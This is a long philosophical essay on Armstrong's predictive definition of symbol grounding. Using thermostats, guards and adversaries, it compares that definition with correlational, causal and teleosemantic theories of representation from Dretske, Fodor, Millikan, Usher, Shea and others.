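Combining detectors does not remove the problem. If the owner connects all three so that any one can raise the alarm, the system catches every break-in in the table, but it also responds to the wind, the bear and the mannequin. A burglar could exploit this by opening the door night after night until the owner stopped responding to the alarm. Someone who weighs the evidence faces a similar choice when the door alarm rings and the guard sees nobody. If she uses both sources well, she will do at least as well on average as with only one, but on some nights she will trust the guard when the door alarm was right.

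### Weak and strong adversaries

Armstrong's temperature example also includes adversaries, whom he ranked by intelligence. The weakest, a "rather dumb agent", tries to make the thermostat, the person and the robot record the wrong temperature. A person who wants the right answer will protect the thermometer, for instance by moving it away from a flame, and so will the robot. Armstrong called the thermostat "completely hopeless" here, since even a child with a candle can fool it.

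The next adversary is very intelligent, though not superintelligent. It might shift the scale of every thermometer in the building by the same amount, so that comparing them wouldn't reveal the change. Armstrong expected the person's estimate to stop tracking the temperature, while the robot would still detect the tricks.

He then asked whether this would show that people do not understand what temperature is. His answer was "Perhaps", because the person does not understand enough about the adversary to undo the manipulation. But not understanding the adversary differs from not understanding temperature. If someone secretly alters a physicist's thermometer, she is missing a fact about the thermometer, but she may still know everything the textbooks say about temperature. She could explain how the altered scale misled her if someone pointed it out. Her error shows that her estimate is a poor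 guide to the temperature in that building, and the predictive definition measures only how good a guide it is.

### No free lunch

Armstrong thought that even the robot must fail somewhere, because it is *computable* (a computer program could do everything it does) and so "some sort of no free lunch theorem" applies to it.

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert 2020), all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. The theorems count only performance on cases the algorithm has not already seen.

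Suppose a guard has learned from experience which of several scenes contain a person, and now faces two new scenes, A and B. There may be a person in both, in A only, in B only, or in neither, and these four cases are equally likely whatever she has seen before. If she guesses "neither", she gets 0, 1, 1 or 2 scenes right, an average of 1. If she guesses "A only", she gets 1, 2, 0 or 1 right, again an average of 1. Every other guess has the same average, so her experience does not help.

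Wolpert gives the example of two scientists with the same set of favourite learning methods. Both test the methods on held-back data, but one then uses the method that did best and the other uses the one that did worst. Without any assumption about which problems they will face, there is no reason to favour the first scientist, because each outperforms the other equally often across all possible problems.

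Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over problems to show that an algorithm which beats guessing on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others. He does not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. Anyone who prefers one algorithm is therefore assuming something about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that many standard algorithms take such an assumption as an input, as a model that the user supplies for each application, and that one can justify the algorithm relative to that model. Similarly, under Armstrong's definition, X represents x only relative to a set of environments.

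The theorems support Armstrong's conclusion, but they don't depend on his premise that the robot is computable. Wolpert counts any rule that turns data into an estimate as a learning algorithm, whether or not a computer could follow it. The theorems also establish more than Armstrong needed, since they compare averages over every possible problem and he needed to show only one failure.

### Two environments that look the same

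A much simpler argument establishes that failure. Suppose a detector receives exactly the same inputs in two environments, but x is true in one and false in the other. For example, one greenhouse contains an intruder, and the other contains a mannequin that looks just like him to a guard at the window. Let i be everything the detector receives, including the results of any tests it carries out, and suppose its verdict X depends only on i, so that X = f(i). Since i is the same in both environments, the verdict is also the same, but the correct verdicts differ, so the detector is wrong in at least one environment.

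Making the detector random does not help. If it outputs "someone is there" with probability q whenever it receives i, it is right with probability q in the first greenhouse and 1 − q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one greenhouse it is right no more than half the time. If the two greenhouses are equally common, X provides 0 bits about x within the pair.

This argument needs a pair of environments that the detector cannot tell apart, but no average over all problems and no assumption about computers. There is no such pair if x is itself one of the inputs, so a device could in principle register the current in its own wire perfectly. For anything further away, the pair is harder to construct if the detector can investigate. The guard can walk in and touch the mannequin, so it must feel like a person as well as look like one. To fool the robot, an environment would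 have to fake the result of every test the robot would think of. This may be impossible in practice, but Armstrong's claim was about all environments, including one in which every test is faked.

Computability matters if the detector has to forecast x before receiving any evidence about it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the computer scientist Shane Legg proved that for any computer program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit, there is a sequence on which the program is wrong at every step. He constructs the sequence by repeatedly running the program on the digits so far and making the next digit the opposite of its prediction.

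A burglar with a copy of the robot's program could do the same. Each afternoon he would run the program on the record of past nights. If it predicted a break-in, he would stay at home, and if it predicted a quiet night, he would go to the greenhouse, so the robot's forecasts would always be wrong. If the robot made its forecasts partly at random, the burglar could choose whichever option it was less likely to predict, and the robot would do little or no better than tossing a coin. But the robot could still catch him by looking into the greenhouse at night, because by then he would have made his choice.

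An uncomputable predictor can escape Legg's trap. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes an ideal predictor that learns to predict every sequence a computer can generate, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) remarks that such universal reliability is theoretically not so hard to achieve. But no computer can run this predictor, and even it could not distinguish two greenhouses that gave it identical evidence.

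Legg's work also helps explain why the robot should be harder to fool than the thermostat. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program only slightly longer than the predictor, consisting of the predictor plus an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can handle all sequences up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg's results are about forecasting digits, so they do not apply directly to a thermostat. But they support the idea behind Armstrong's ranking, that something as simple as a candle can defeat a simple detector and that a detector must be complicated if only "stupidly complicated" environments can defeat it.

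A situation that fools a thermostat doesn't show that the thermostat represents nothing, since people and superintelligent robots also fail in some environments. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong likewise calls perfect grounding far too strong a condition, noting that a convincing human-like robot in poor light might mislead someone counting the people in a room.

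### What the right information could correct

Armstrong suggested another difference between a person and a thermostat. A person fooled by a strong adversary might be able to correct the error if given the right information, but no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. If someone tells the guard that the table by the door is a burglar in disguise, she will look at it more closely, whereas telling the thermostat that there is a candle beneath it has no effect.

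The identical-inputs argument helps explain this difference. Until someone warns the guard, a greenhouse with an ordinary table and one with a disguised burglar give her the same evidence. A warning makes her inputs differ, so she can give different verdicts. The thermostat cannot receive the warning. Its strip is equally warm whether or not someone has mentioned the candle, and the warning can help only a person watching the thermostat.

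A householder can give the thermostat a correction that helps. Suppose the sun makes the sensor 4 °C too warm and she wants the room at 20 °C. She can turn the dial to 24 °C, and the furnace will keep the room at the right temperature. On many electronic thermostats she could instead enter a correction of −4 °C, which would also correct the displayed temperature. In either case, she has worked out what is wrong and how large the error is. The thermostat accepts one number, and when the sun moves off the sensor, the correction will itself cause an error of 4 °C. The guard, by contrast, can use a spoken, written or gestured warning, infer things from it that nobody has told her, and stop relying on it when the situation changes.

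Adding inputs alone would not close this gap. A thermostat with a microphone would receive the warning about the candle, but it would still make the same error unless something inside it used the warning to change the reading. Armstrong's distinction therefore concerns how much a system can do with what it receives, and it is probably a matter of degree. An electronic thermostat that ignored sudden jumps in temperature could correct for a candle in some cases, and one could keep improving it.

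A person who is open to correction can also be misled in new ways. The burglar can phone the guard and say that the man she sees in the greenhouse is a mannequin, but he cannot fool the door alarm that way. Armstrong later considered a meteorologist who changes a correct estimate of the temperature because a respected colleague has lied to her. One could say that she did not fully understand temperature, or that she understood it but misjudged her colleague. Armstrong accepted that choosing between these descriptions is partly a matter of judgement.

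Armstrong thought that the more intelligent an adversary became, the harder people would find it even to understand its tricks, until no explanation they could follow would undo the deception. A fooled person would then be in much the same position as the thermostat, at least with respect to that adversary.

### Keeping a reading tied to its subject

*Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, uses the term *reference maintenance* for the work of keeping a reading tied to a distant quantity when the connection can break in many ways. A person who guards a thermometer against tampering is doing this work.

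The post's example is a laptop whose battery indicator reads "84%". The reading means that certain lights in the screen are on, that the display program received the number 84, and that the battery's circuitry calculated 84. It is also supposed to mean that the battery is about 84% charged. The meanings closer to the screen are more robust, because fewer things can come between the reading and what it is about. A fault in the battery's circuitry can make the indicator wrong about the charge while it remains right about the number the display program received.

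One way to estimate a battery's charge is to start when the battery is full and keep subtracting the current that flows out, multiplied by the time it flows. Small errors accumulate. Suppose the battery holds 5,000 milliampere-hours and the current meter reads 10 milliamperes too low. After ten hours the estimate is too high by 100 milliampere-hours, or 2% of capacity. Resetting the estimate whenever the battery is full removes the accumulated error. This simple error correction makes the estimate a better guide to the charge, but not to the meter's output.

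The post concludes that the reading is supposed to be about the battery's charge, because the various corrections all help keep the reading in line with that charge. The charge is therefore the standard for judging whether the indicator is broken or whether someone has *spoofed* it by feeding it false inputs. The designers had this standard in mind, but the post argues that it does not depend on their intentions, because many products of evolution also maintain reference without an explicit designer.

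This could help to choose between descriptions that the predictive definition ranks equally. A simple thermostat's reading follows the current in a wire at least as well as it follows the room's temperature, and the current is no harder to define. Unless the thermostat corrects for differences between the two, nothing in it favours saying that the reading is about the temperature. Suppose instead that a thermostat has three sensors in different parts of the room and uses the two that agree most closely. If someone holds a candle under one sensor, the thermostat ignores that sensor. Its reading still follows the room's temperature but no longer follows the current from that sensor, which is a reason to say that the reading is about the room.

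The reason is not conclusive, because the reading also follows what most of the sensors indicate. A burglar with two candles could heat most of the sensors above the room's temperature, and the reading would follow the sensors. Error correction of this kind compares inputs with one another, so it cannot detect a deception that leaves them all consistent. The battery indicator has the same limit.

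The laptop's designers compensated in advance for the sources of error they expected, but a person can add new checks. A guard who becomes suspicious can devise a test that nobody prepared for her, such as throwing a stone at the table. The post treats this ability as a matter of autonomy, because a system that functions on its own in a changing world has to maintain its own connections with distant things. On this view, people do most of that maintenance for an ordinary thermostat by installing it on a shaded wall and keeping candles away.

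### The deceived believer

When the burglar comes disguised as a table, the guard looks in and concludes that the greenhouse is empty. We would naturally say that she has a false belief about whether someone is there, but the predictive definition seems to rule this out.

1. The guard falsely believes that nobody is in the greenhouse.
2. A false belief about whether somebody is in the greenhouse must represent whether somebody is there.
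3. By Armstrong's definition, X represents x in a set of environments only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within that set.
4. In the set of environments that the adversary creates, the guard's X does not predict x well.
5. So in that set her X does not represent x, and she has no belief about x that could be false.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, that a successful deception gives its victim a false belief. If the definition is right, the deception removes the victim's belief instead.

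One could deny that the guard is wrong, because her X goes with "either nobody is there or somebody is there in a very good disguise", which is true. Mimicry in animals raises the same puzzle. A bird that avoids a harmless drone fly seems to have learned something true, that the insect is a bee or a mimic of one. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, point out that the bird is then not misled, so mimicry, a standard example of deception, would not count as deception on the traditional definition. They take this as a reason to look for a different account of what signals mean. Allowing such either-or descriptions would also make every deceived person right about something, if the description were chosen carefully enough. Armstrong's rule that x must make sense without reference to X excludes them, at least when "a very good disguise" means one that would fool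 the guard.

A better reply separates what determines a state's content from what makes the state accurate. Ordinary environments determine the content. If the greenhouse is empty 99 times in 100 when the guard's verdict on an ordinary night is "nobody", then her verdict has the content that the greenhouse is empty. It keeps that content in unusual environments, so when the burglar comes disguised as a table, her verdict of "nobody" is false because he is inside.

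This reply blocks the last step of the argument. The guard's X represents x within the ordinary set of environments, though not within the adversary's, and that is enough for her to have a false belief on this occasion. The reply also handles the burglar who makes the alarm wrong every night better than the bare definition does. By mutual information alone, the alarm is an excellent symbol for whether someone is inside, but if its content comes from ordinary nights, when it rings for intruders, it misrepresents the greenhouse every time.

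Similar puzzles arise for theories of animal signals. Jonathan Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* examines Brian Skyrms's theory, which implies that no signal can be false. Birch discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. A vervet sometimes gives the leopard call when it sees a cheetah, which looks like a false alarm. For Skyrms, a call rules out a situation only if the probability of that situation, given the call, is zero. He identifies probabilities with how often things happen, so a call never occurs in a situation it rules out. Since a call can be false only if it occurs in such a situation, no call can be false on this theory.

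Birch's remedy has the same form as the reply about the guard. It builds on Dennis Stampe's 1977 proposal that a state represents whatever it would indicate under certain "fidelity conditions". If only leopards would set off the leopard call under those conditions, the call represents that a leopard is near, and it is false when the conditions fail and a cheetah sets it off. Birch reports that nearly forty years after Stampe's proposal, there was no agreement on a principled way to specify the conditions. Similarly, for the guard, we must specify which nights are ordinary. We cannot define them as the nights on which she is right, because then any state would be a perfect guide on its own ordinary nights.

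The reply also makes it harder to deny that thermostats represent temperature. In ordinary living rooms, the state of the thermostat's strip predicts quite well whether the room is too cold, so it gets its content in the same way as the guard's verdict. When a child holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, the strip bends as it would in a warm one. By the same reasoning, the thermostat then falsely represents the room as warm. Being easy to fool no longer shows that the thermostat represents nothing, because it can misrepresent the room only if it represents it.

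This undermines Armstrong's explanation of Searle's denial, which was that the thermostat performs poorly across environments in general. If ordinary environments fix the content, poor performance elsewhere means only that the thermostat is often wrong. The guard would still be right in far more environments and able to correct more of her mistakes. Requiring a system to do some reference maintenance of its own before its states can have content would exclude the ordinary thermostat but not the one with three sensors, and few people who deny that the ordinary model has beliefs would change their minds because of two more sensors.

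## Whether correlation is enough for representation

Armstrong's definition requires only that X predict x well. Philosophers have been trying to explain representation by correlation or causation since the 1970s, and many came to think that representation requires something more. They disagree about what else it requires, and so about what a thermostat represents.

### Which of the two represents the other

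Unlike mutual information, representation is not symmetric. A closed switch may represent a cold room, even though the room does not represent the switch.

Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, examines Dan Lloyd's attempt to solve this problem with probabilities. Lloyd proposed in *Simple Minds* (1989) that an event r can represent an event o only if r's occurrence changes the probability of o. That relation is symmetric too, so Lloyd added a rule that b depends on a if P(a|b), the probability of a given b, is greater than P(b|a).

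The example below applies the rule to three thermostats. Each is wrong in 2% of trials, and the room is too cold in half of the trials.

| The thermostat's errors | P(cold\|closed) | P(closed\|cold) | Result of Lloyd's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in cold rooms | 1 | 0.96 | The switch depends on the room |
| Equally in cold and warm rooms | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither |
| Only in warm rooms | 0.96 | 1 | The room depends on the switch |

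With the last thermostat, the rule makes the room the candidate for representing the switch. This happens because P(a|b)/P(b|a) always equals P(a)/P(b), so the rule only compares how common the two events are. The rarer event always counts as depending on the more common one.

Armstrong avoids the problem by stipulating that X is inside an agent and x is outside it. But he calls a thermostat an agent, so it is hard to see why the air in the room should not be one too. The air's temperature predicts the position of a switch outside the air, so without some restriction on what an agent is, the temperature is a symbol for the switch.

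Another remedy is to require x to cause X. This works for a thermometer, which does not affect the weather. But a thermostat affects the room, because a closed switch starts the furnace. If every effect that predicts its cause also represented that cause, a warm room would represent that the switch was recently closed.

A better answer depends on how the switch and the room's warmth are used. The furnace responds to the switch in a way that suits a cold room, but normally nothing uses the room's warmth as a guide to the switch. However, someone who comes home to a warm hall may conclude that the heating has been on, and for that person the warmth is a sign of the switch's earlier position.

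### Signs that nothing uses

In a dry region, a tree grows a wide ring in a wet year and a narrow ring in a dry one. The rings therefore predict past rainfall, and scientists use them to reconstruct the climate of past centuries, but the tree does not use them.

If correlation is enough for the rings to represent rainfall, then nearly everything represents something. Artiga and Sebastián point out that any state with causes and effects carries information about them. They distinguish why a state represents one thing rather than another from why it represents anything at all. In their view, information alone cannot explain why a state represents anything, because it is too common.

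Alex Flint made a similar argument in *The Accumulation of Knowledge*, a 2021 series of online posts about why knowledge is not just mutual information. In one of his examples, light from a rock's surroundings disturbs the electrons in the rock's surface. The rock therefore has a great deal of mutual information with its surroundings, but it doesn't come to know anything. Flint then considered counting only information in digital form. By that standard, a video camera that records constantly would accumulate more knowledge than a person, although the person is much better at building models of the world and acting on them.

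A video recording arguably does represent the street it shows, even if the camera knows nothing about the street, so the rock is the more useful example here. Flint also rejected defining knowledge by its effects on action. If somebody maps a coastline and the map is destroyed before anyone can use it, the mapmaker still gained knowledge while drawing it. So it would be too strict to require that somebody use a representation. McCarthy's thermostat with its wires cut raises the same difficulty.

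Having effects is also not enough to make something a representation. Lloyd's theory required a representation to be able to cause another representation or some noticeable behaviour. Aizawa's counterexample was an arrangement of dominoes in a box. The first domino knocks over two others. A further domino falls only if both of these do, and it sets off a line of dominoes, the last of which starts a motor that moves the whole box. This arrangement meets all of Lloyd's conditions, but Aizawa thought that the later dominoes mean nothing, because their falling merely carries the information that the first one fell.

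A thermostat is part of a chain of causes that runs from the air to the furnace, much as a domino is part of a chain of falling dominoes. Anyone who thinks thermostats represent something and dominoes do not has to find a relevant difference between them.

Fred Dretske distinguished indication from representation in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, which Stich (1990) sets out and criticizes in *Building Belief*. For Dretske, one thing indicates another if it would not occur without the other. Most indicators have no further role, but an indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the *function* of indicating. In learning, this happens when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates the light even before training, but has no connection with pressing. Training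 creates the connection, because pressing the bar when that state occurs brings food. Dretske counted the state from then on as a representation, and as at least a simple belief.

Dretske described thermostats in the same way. The maker builds the metal strip into the switch because the strip's bend indicates the temperature. This gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature, so the strip represents it. Nobody gave a tree's rings that kind of function, or gave the room's temperature the function of indicating the state of the switch. Whether the dominoes represent anything depends on why someone set them up.

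For Dretske, a function that comes from a designer is enough for representation, though he regarded it as borrowed. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's example of a doorbell, which has the job of signaling that someone is pressing the button only because we gave it that job. To explain minds, Dretske needed functions that nobody assigns, and he looked for them in biological needs and in learning. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that he also used the thermostat to illustrate how reasons produce action. The indicator of the room's temperature corresponds to a belief and the chosen temperature to a desire, and it takes both to turn on the furnace. This is an analogy, and the thermostat's indicator has its role because of the maker's reasons, not because the thermostat learned anything.

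### Room for error

Suppose someone leaves an ice pack on a thermostat in a warm room, and the switch closes. The switch seems to be wrong about the room. But, as with the disguised burglar, we can remove the error by saying that the closed switch represents "the room is cold or there is an ice pack on the thermostat", which is true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, shows how long such descriptions can become. If a thermometer's glass has a small hole, some of the alcohol leaks out and the column is too short. A column 3.5 centimetres high might therefore mean that it is 10 °C and the glass is intact, 10.5 °C with a small hole, or 11 °C with a larger one. If a state represents only what it guarantees, the column represents this whole list, together with everything else that could have gone wrong, so it can never be mistaken.

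An imperfect correlation leaves room for error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) observe in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with.

It is harder to justify choosing "the room is cold" over descriptions that fit the switch better. Armstrong's penalty for complicated definitions excludes long lists, but a short addition can improve the fit a great deal. The thermostat that spends half its time on a wall where the sun keeps its switch open provides 0.27 bits about whether the room is too cold, but 0.73 bits about whether the room is too cold *and the sensor is in the shade*. If the switch represents the second condition, it is not an error for it to be open when the room is cold and the sensor is in the sun. Ryder calls this the problem of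 ideal epistemic conditions. The state of affairs that best matches a representation often includes good conditions for detecting something, and we do not normally think of those conditions as part of what is represented.

### Statistical theories of error

Marius Usher's theory is one of the closest to Armstrong's, because it also uses mutual information. On Usher's theory, an inner state R represents a thing S if S is more likely than anything else to produce R, and S is more likely when R occurs than when any other inner state occurs. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the second condition with a state that responds to dogs and another that responds to all mammals. Both may occur when a dog is near, but a dog is more likely when the first occurs, so only the first represents dogs.

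Usher adds in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004) that S must be among the causes of R, and argues that errors do not require a malfunction. Brains are noisy, so even a healthy one sometimes puts things in the wrong category. *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), in which he first presented the theory, says that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, even when something else caused it this time.

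On Usher's theory, a state can represent something even if most of its occurrences are false alarms. Suppose a rabbit's alarm state occurs in 90% of its encounters with foxes and in 10% of its encounters with harmless noises, and 1 encounter in 100 is with a fox. In 1,000 encounters, 9 of the 10 foxes set off the alarm, but so do 99 of the 990 noises, so 11 in 12 alarms are false. The alarm still represents foxes on this theory, because a fox is much more likely than a noise to set it off.

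Armstrong's definition does worse with this example. The alarm reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fox only from 0.081 to 0.056 bits, so it does not predict foxes well. The alarm still makes sense for a rabbit, because running from a noise does little harm and ignoring a fox can be fatal.

Usher's requirement that S be *more* likely than anything else to produce R can also make what R represents too specific. The technician's switch closes in 98% of rooms that are too cold, but it may close in every room below 10 °C. The closed switch would then represent only very cold rooms. Aizawa raised the same objection to Lloyd, who held that an inner state represents the event with the highest probability given that state. If a device that hunts cardinals responds best to large males at close range, its inner state might mean "large male cardinal two feet away", and the device would be in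 error whenever it caught a small female.

Aizawa also objected that the most probable event, given almost any inner state, is something very general, such as the presence of a physical object. Mutual information avoids this result because a physical object is always present, so the inner state can't reduce any uncertainty about it. Armstrong also avoids the problem of the large male cardinal, because he allows one state to be a symbol for several things.

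Usher's second condition oddly implies that if one of a thermostat's two sensors is slightly more reliable, only that sensor's reading represents the temperature, even though the designer installed both to measure it. Artiga and Sebastián make this objection using sight and hearing, which can both represent the path of a moving object.

Chris Eliasmith's similar theory allows for error in the same way, since a state can sometimes occur without the cause it usually depends on. Both theories imply that a thermostat's state represents the cold strip rather than the cold room, just as they imply that a brain state represents the thalamus rather than faces. Eliasmith tried to prevent such results by excluding anything that a computational description of the system already connects with the inner state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this excludes too much, because some brain states do represent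 other brain states, and too little, because it does not exclude things just outside the body, such as light on its way to the eye. It also does not exclude the air touching a thermostat's strip. Neither theory uses a designer's purpose to determine what a state represents.

Brian Skyrms described the content of a signal as the way it changes the probabilities of states of the world. In the technician's trials, a closed switch raises the probability of "too cold" from 0.5 to 0.98 and lowers that of "warm enough" from 0.5 to 0.02. The base-2 logarithm of each new probability divided by the old one gives changes of +0.97 and −4.64 bits. On his account, these two numbers are the closed switch's content, and they would be the same if nobody had designed the thermostat.

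Birch observed that, on this theory, a signal can't be false, because the states it rules out never occur when it is sent. But Skyrms had another way to allow for error. A signal carries *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that is not actual. A closed switch in a warm room does both. However, this definition is too broad, because even a correct signal carries misinformation unless it is perfectly precise. If the room is at 17 °C, for example, a closed switch raises the probability of 17 °C, but also that of 18 °C, which is not the actual temperature.

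Isaac (2018) defends a related theory but explains error differently. Information theory usually assumes that a source is *ergodic*, which roughly means that a long enough sample reveals its true statistics. Isaac suggests that misrepresentation may be possible where this assumption fails. This might apply to a thermostat moved from a shaded wall to a sunny one, because the frequencies that gave its signals their content no longer hold.

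### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to find the correct content by asking which causal connections depend on others. Cold rooms close the thermostat's switch, and so do ice packs, but ice packs do so only because they chill the metal as a cold room would. If cold rooms did not close the switch, ice packs would not either. But if ice packs did not, perhaps because a cage kept them away, cold rooms still would. The connection with ice packs depends on the connection with cold rooms, but not the other way round. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. On this account, the closed switch would represent a cold room, and would misrepresent a warm room if an ice pack had closed it.

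In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins argues that the asymmetry is partly an illusion. His example is someone who mistakes shrews for mice, but the argument also works for thermostats. If cold rooms stop closing the switch because the metal no longer bends, ice packs will fail too, as Fodor needs. But if they stop because something shields the metal from the air, an ice pack pressed against the metal will still close the switch. Similarly, ice packs might fail because a cage keeps them off the metal or because the metal no longer bends. We get the asymmetry only if we imagine that cold rooms fail because the metal has changed and ice packs fail because of a cage.

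Cummins also describes a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise by catching shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and could not tell one from a shrew, but she knows that only mice work in the potion. She has a connection with shrews because the tribe wants mice, and with mice because she trained on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, but she is trying to catch a mouse.

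For a thermostat, Fodor's test more naturally favours the strip. Cold rooms and ice packs both close the switch by cooling the strip, and a cold strip would close it even if the room had no effect. Fodor had a reply to this kind of problem in people. Someone can come to think that there is a tuba nearby by seeing it, hearing it or reading a note about it, and there is no limit to the patterns of sensation that could lead to the thought. These patterns have the tuba in common, so the thought is about the tuba. The reply does not apply to a simple thermostat, because it has only one route from the room to the switch.

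The designer's intentions make no difference to asymmetric dependence. Fodor also offered his theory only as a sufficient condition, and applied it to symbols in the mind. He could therefore deny that a thermostat represents anything, including the coldness of its own strip.

### Which link in the chain

Armstrong's choice between temperature and current is an example of a general problem. The switch's position correlates with the temperature of the room, but it correlates at least as closely with the temperature of the air touching the strip, the temperature of the strip itself and how far the strip bends. A theory of representation has to explain why the switch's position represents the temperature of the room rather than one of these, if it does.

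Lloyd's answer was to use more than one channel. He imagined a creature called Squint, which lives on a flat surface and has two light detectors pointing in slightly different directions. Squint moves forward when both detectors fire at once. One detector cannot tell a near light from a distant one in the same direction, but a single light sets off both detectors only in the region where their fields of view cross. Lloyd concluded that Squint's inner state represents a light in that region.

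Aizawa found two faults with this. A light in that region can set off the detectors only if its light travels to them, so, given the inner state, the travelling light is at least as probable as its source. Two channels are also unnecessary, because someone deaf in one ear still hears a trumpet and does not merely represent vibrations in the working ear. The same doubts apply to the thermostat that compares three sensors.

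Dretske relied on function to choose between the links, and Stich doubted that it could. When the experimenter closes a switch, the light in the rat's box comes on and pressing the bar starts to deliver food. The rat's brain state therefore indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed, that pressing will produce food, and that pressing will produce Rat Chow. Stich had no idea which of these the state has the function of indicating. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Peter Godfrey-Smith likewise argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. A thermostat's maker can presumably tell us that the strip is there to indicate the temperature of the room, but the rat's brain state was shaped by evolution and training, so there is no maker to ask.

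Ruth Millikan objected to the idea that a thing's function could be to indicate something. In her sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind continue to exist. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood. But whether a signal carries information depends on how it came about, which is not one of its effects.

Millikan therefore looked at what happens after the signal. Every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau explains the idea with vervet monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys that hear a leopard alarm climb trees, and those that hear an eagle alarm look up. Each call represents the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. Climbing a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the call that prompts it means that there is a leopard.

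In a thermostat, the producer is the strip and the consumer is the furnace. The furnace responds to a closed switch by heating the room, and this response does its job if the room is too cold, whatever the temperature of the strip. The closed switch therefore represents that the room is too cold, and it misrepresents the room when an ice pack closes it in a warm room. This is a clear advantage over the statistical theories, which have to single out the room even though other causes in the chain correlate better with the switch. A tree's rings represent nothing on this theory, because the tree has no consumer for them. A nervous rabbit's alarm doesn't have to be reliable, only right often enough for running away to have helped rabbits survive.

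It is still somewhat unclear what the consumer needs. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the state that triggers the snap represents flies. Usher points out that the frog needs food to survive, so it is not clear why, on Millikan's theory, the state should represent flies rather than food. The same question applies to the furnace. If its job is to keep people comfortable, heating an empty house does no good, and a closed switch in a cold, empty house might be false. Whether the closed switch means "the room is too cold" or "somebody here is too cold" depends on how we describe the furnace's job.

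In Millikan's theory, artefacts can have functions, which come from their makers' intentions. But functions of either kind depend on history. Ryder discusses the case of Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Swampman would talk and behave as the person does, but on most theories of this kind his thoughts would at first have no content, because nothing in him has a history of selection or learning. Millikan accepted this result. Usher regards it as a serious drawback, since Swampman can sort and identify things as well as anyone.

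The result is easier to accept for a thermostat. If lightning assembled one on the wall of a cabin, its switch would predict the cabin's temperature as well as any other thermostat's switch, so by Armstrong's definition it would represent the temperature. On Millikan's theory it would represent nothing until somebody adopted it for heating the cabin. Dretske took a similar view of a car that a whirlwind assembles by chance. The needle of its fuel gauge moves with the level of petrol but has no function, so it doesn't represent the level.

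### Success at a task

In Nicholas Shea's theory, producing an outcome is a system's task function if the system does so robustly, in varied circumstances, and because of natural selection, learning, its own survival or deliberate design. An inner state represents whatever it correlates with if that correlation directly explains how the system performs this function.

The word "directly" determines whether the relevant correlation is with the room's temperature or the strip's. A thermostat's task is to keep the room near 20 °C. The switch's correlation with the room's temperature explains why the thermostat succeeds. Its correlation with the strip's temperature explains the success only because the strip's temperature follows the room's. So if the thermostat represents anything on this theory, it represents the room's temperature.

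Shea also allows content to come from structure. A rat's brain may have cells that respond to particular places, connected in a way that mirrors the layout of a maze, and the rat may use those connections to choose a route. A thermostat's metal strip has some structure like this, since the order of its bends matches the order of temperatures. An ordinary thermostat makes little use of it, because the switch responds only to whether the bend has passed a threshold. A heater that burned harder the further the strip bent would use much more of it.

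Whether a thermostat qualifies is less clear. A designer's purpose can supply the task, but Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, interprets Shea's conditions as excluding thermostats. Her first reason is that a thermostat cannot persist through obstacles, because the whole device stops working if one part breaks. This seems too strict, since brain damage can also stop a rat from finding food, and a working thermostat does restore the temperature after someone leaves a window open.

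Salay's other reason is better. Shea holds that talk of representation must explain something that a description of the system's internal causes does not. A rat may reach its food by a short route, a long one or a detour, and a list of nerve signals would not show what these have in common. A thermostat, by contrast, always does the same thing. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, observes that a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that might tempt us to describe a thermostat in terms of goals or thoughts. McCarthy points out that one set of beliefs fits thermostats with different mechanisms, but this does not show that any one thermostat does something its mechanism leaves unexplained.

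Downes's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes a newer proposal, that a state's content depends on what it anticipates, not on what caused it in the past. On this view, a creature that cannot yet tell two things apart can still mistake one for the other if it is likely to learn the difference. A bird may avoid a harmless butterfly because it looks like a poisonous one. The bird may later learn to tell them apart, and its present response is a mistake by that later standard. An ordinary thermostat does not learn to tell an ice pack from a cold room, so it has no such standard of its own.

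### What the predictive definition measures

Armstrong's definition is too broad to be a full theory of representation, because tree rings, rocks and the air in a room all have states that predict something outside them. It also doesn't explain by itself why a closed switch is about the room rather than the strip. The theories that best answer both problems add a condition about what the state is for, or what it helps a system do.

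Meeting the definition is not necessary for representation either. The rabbit's alarm represents foxes, or at least danger, although it predicts them poorly. A thermostat made with its switch jammed shut predicts nothing, but a buyer could reasonably complain that it always shows the room as too cold. Thoughts about things that do not exist, such as Sherlock Holmes, are another exception.

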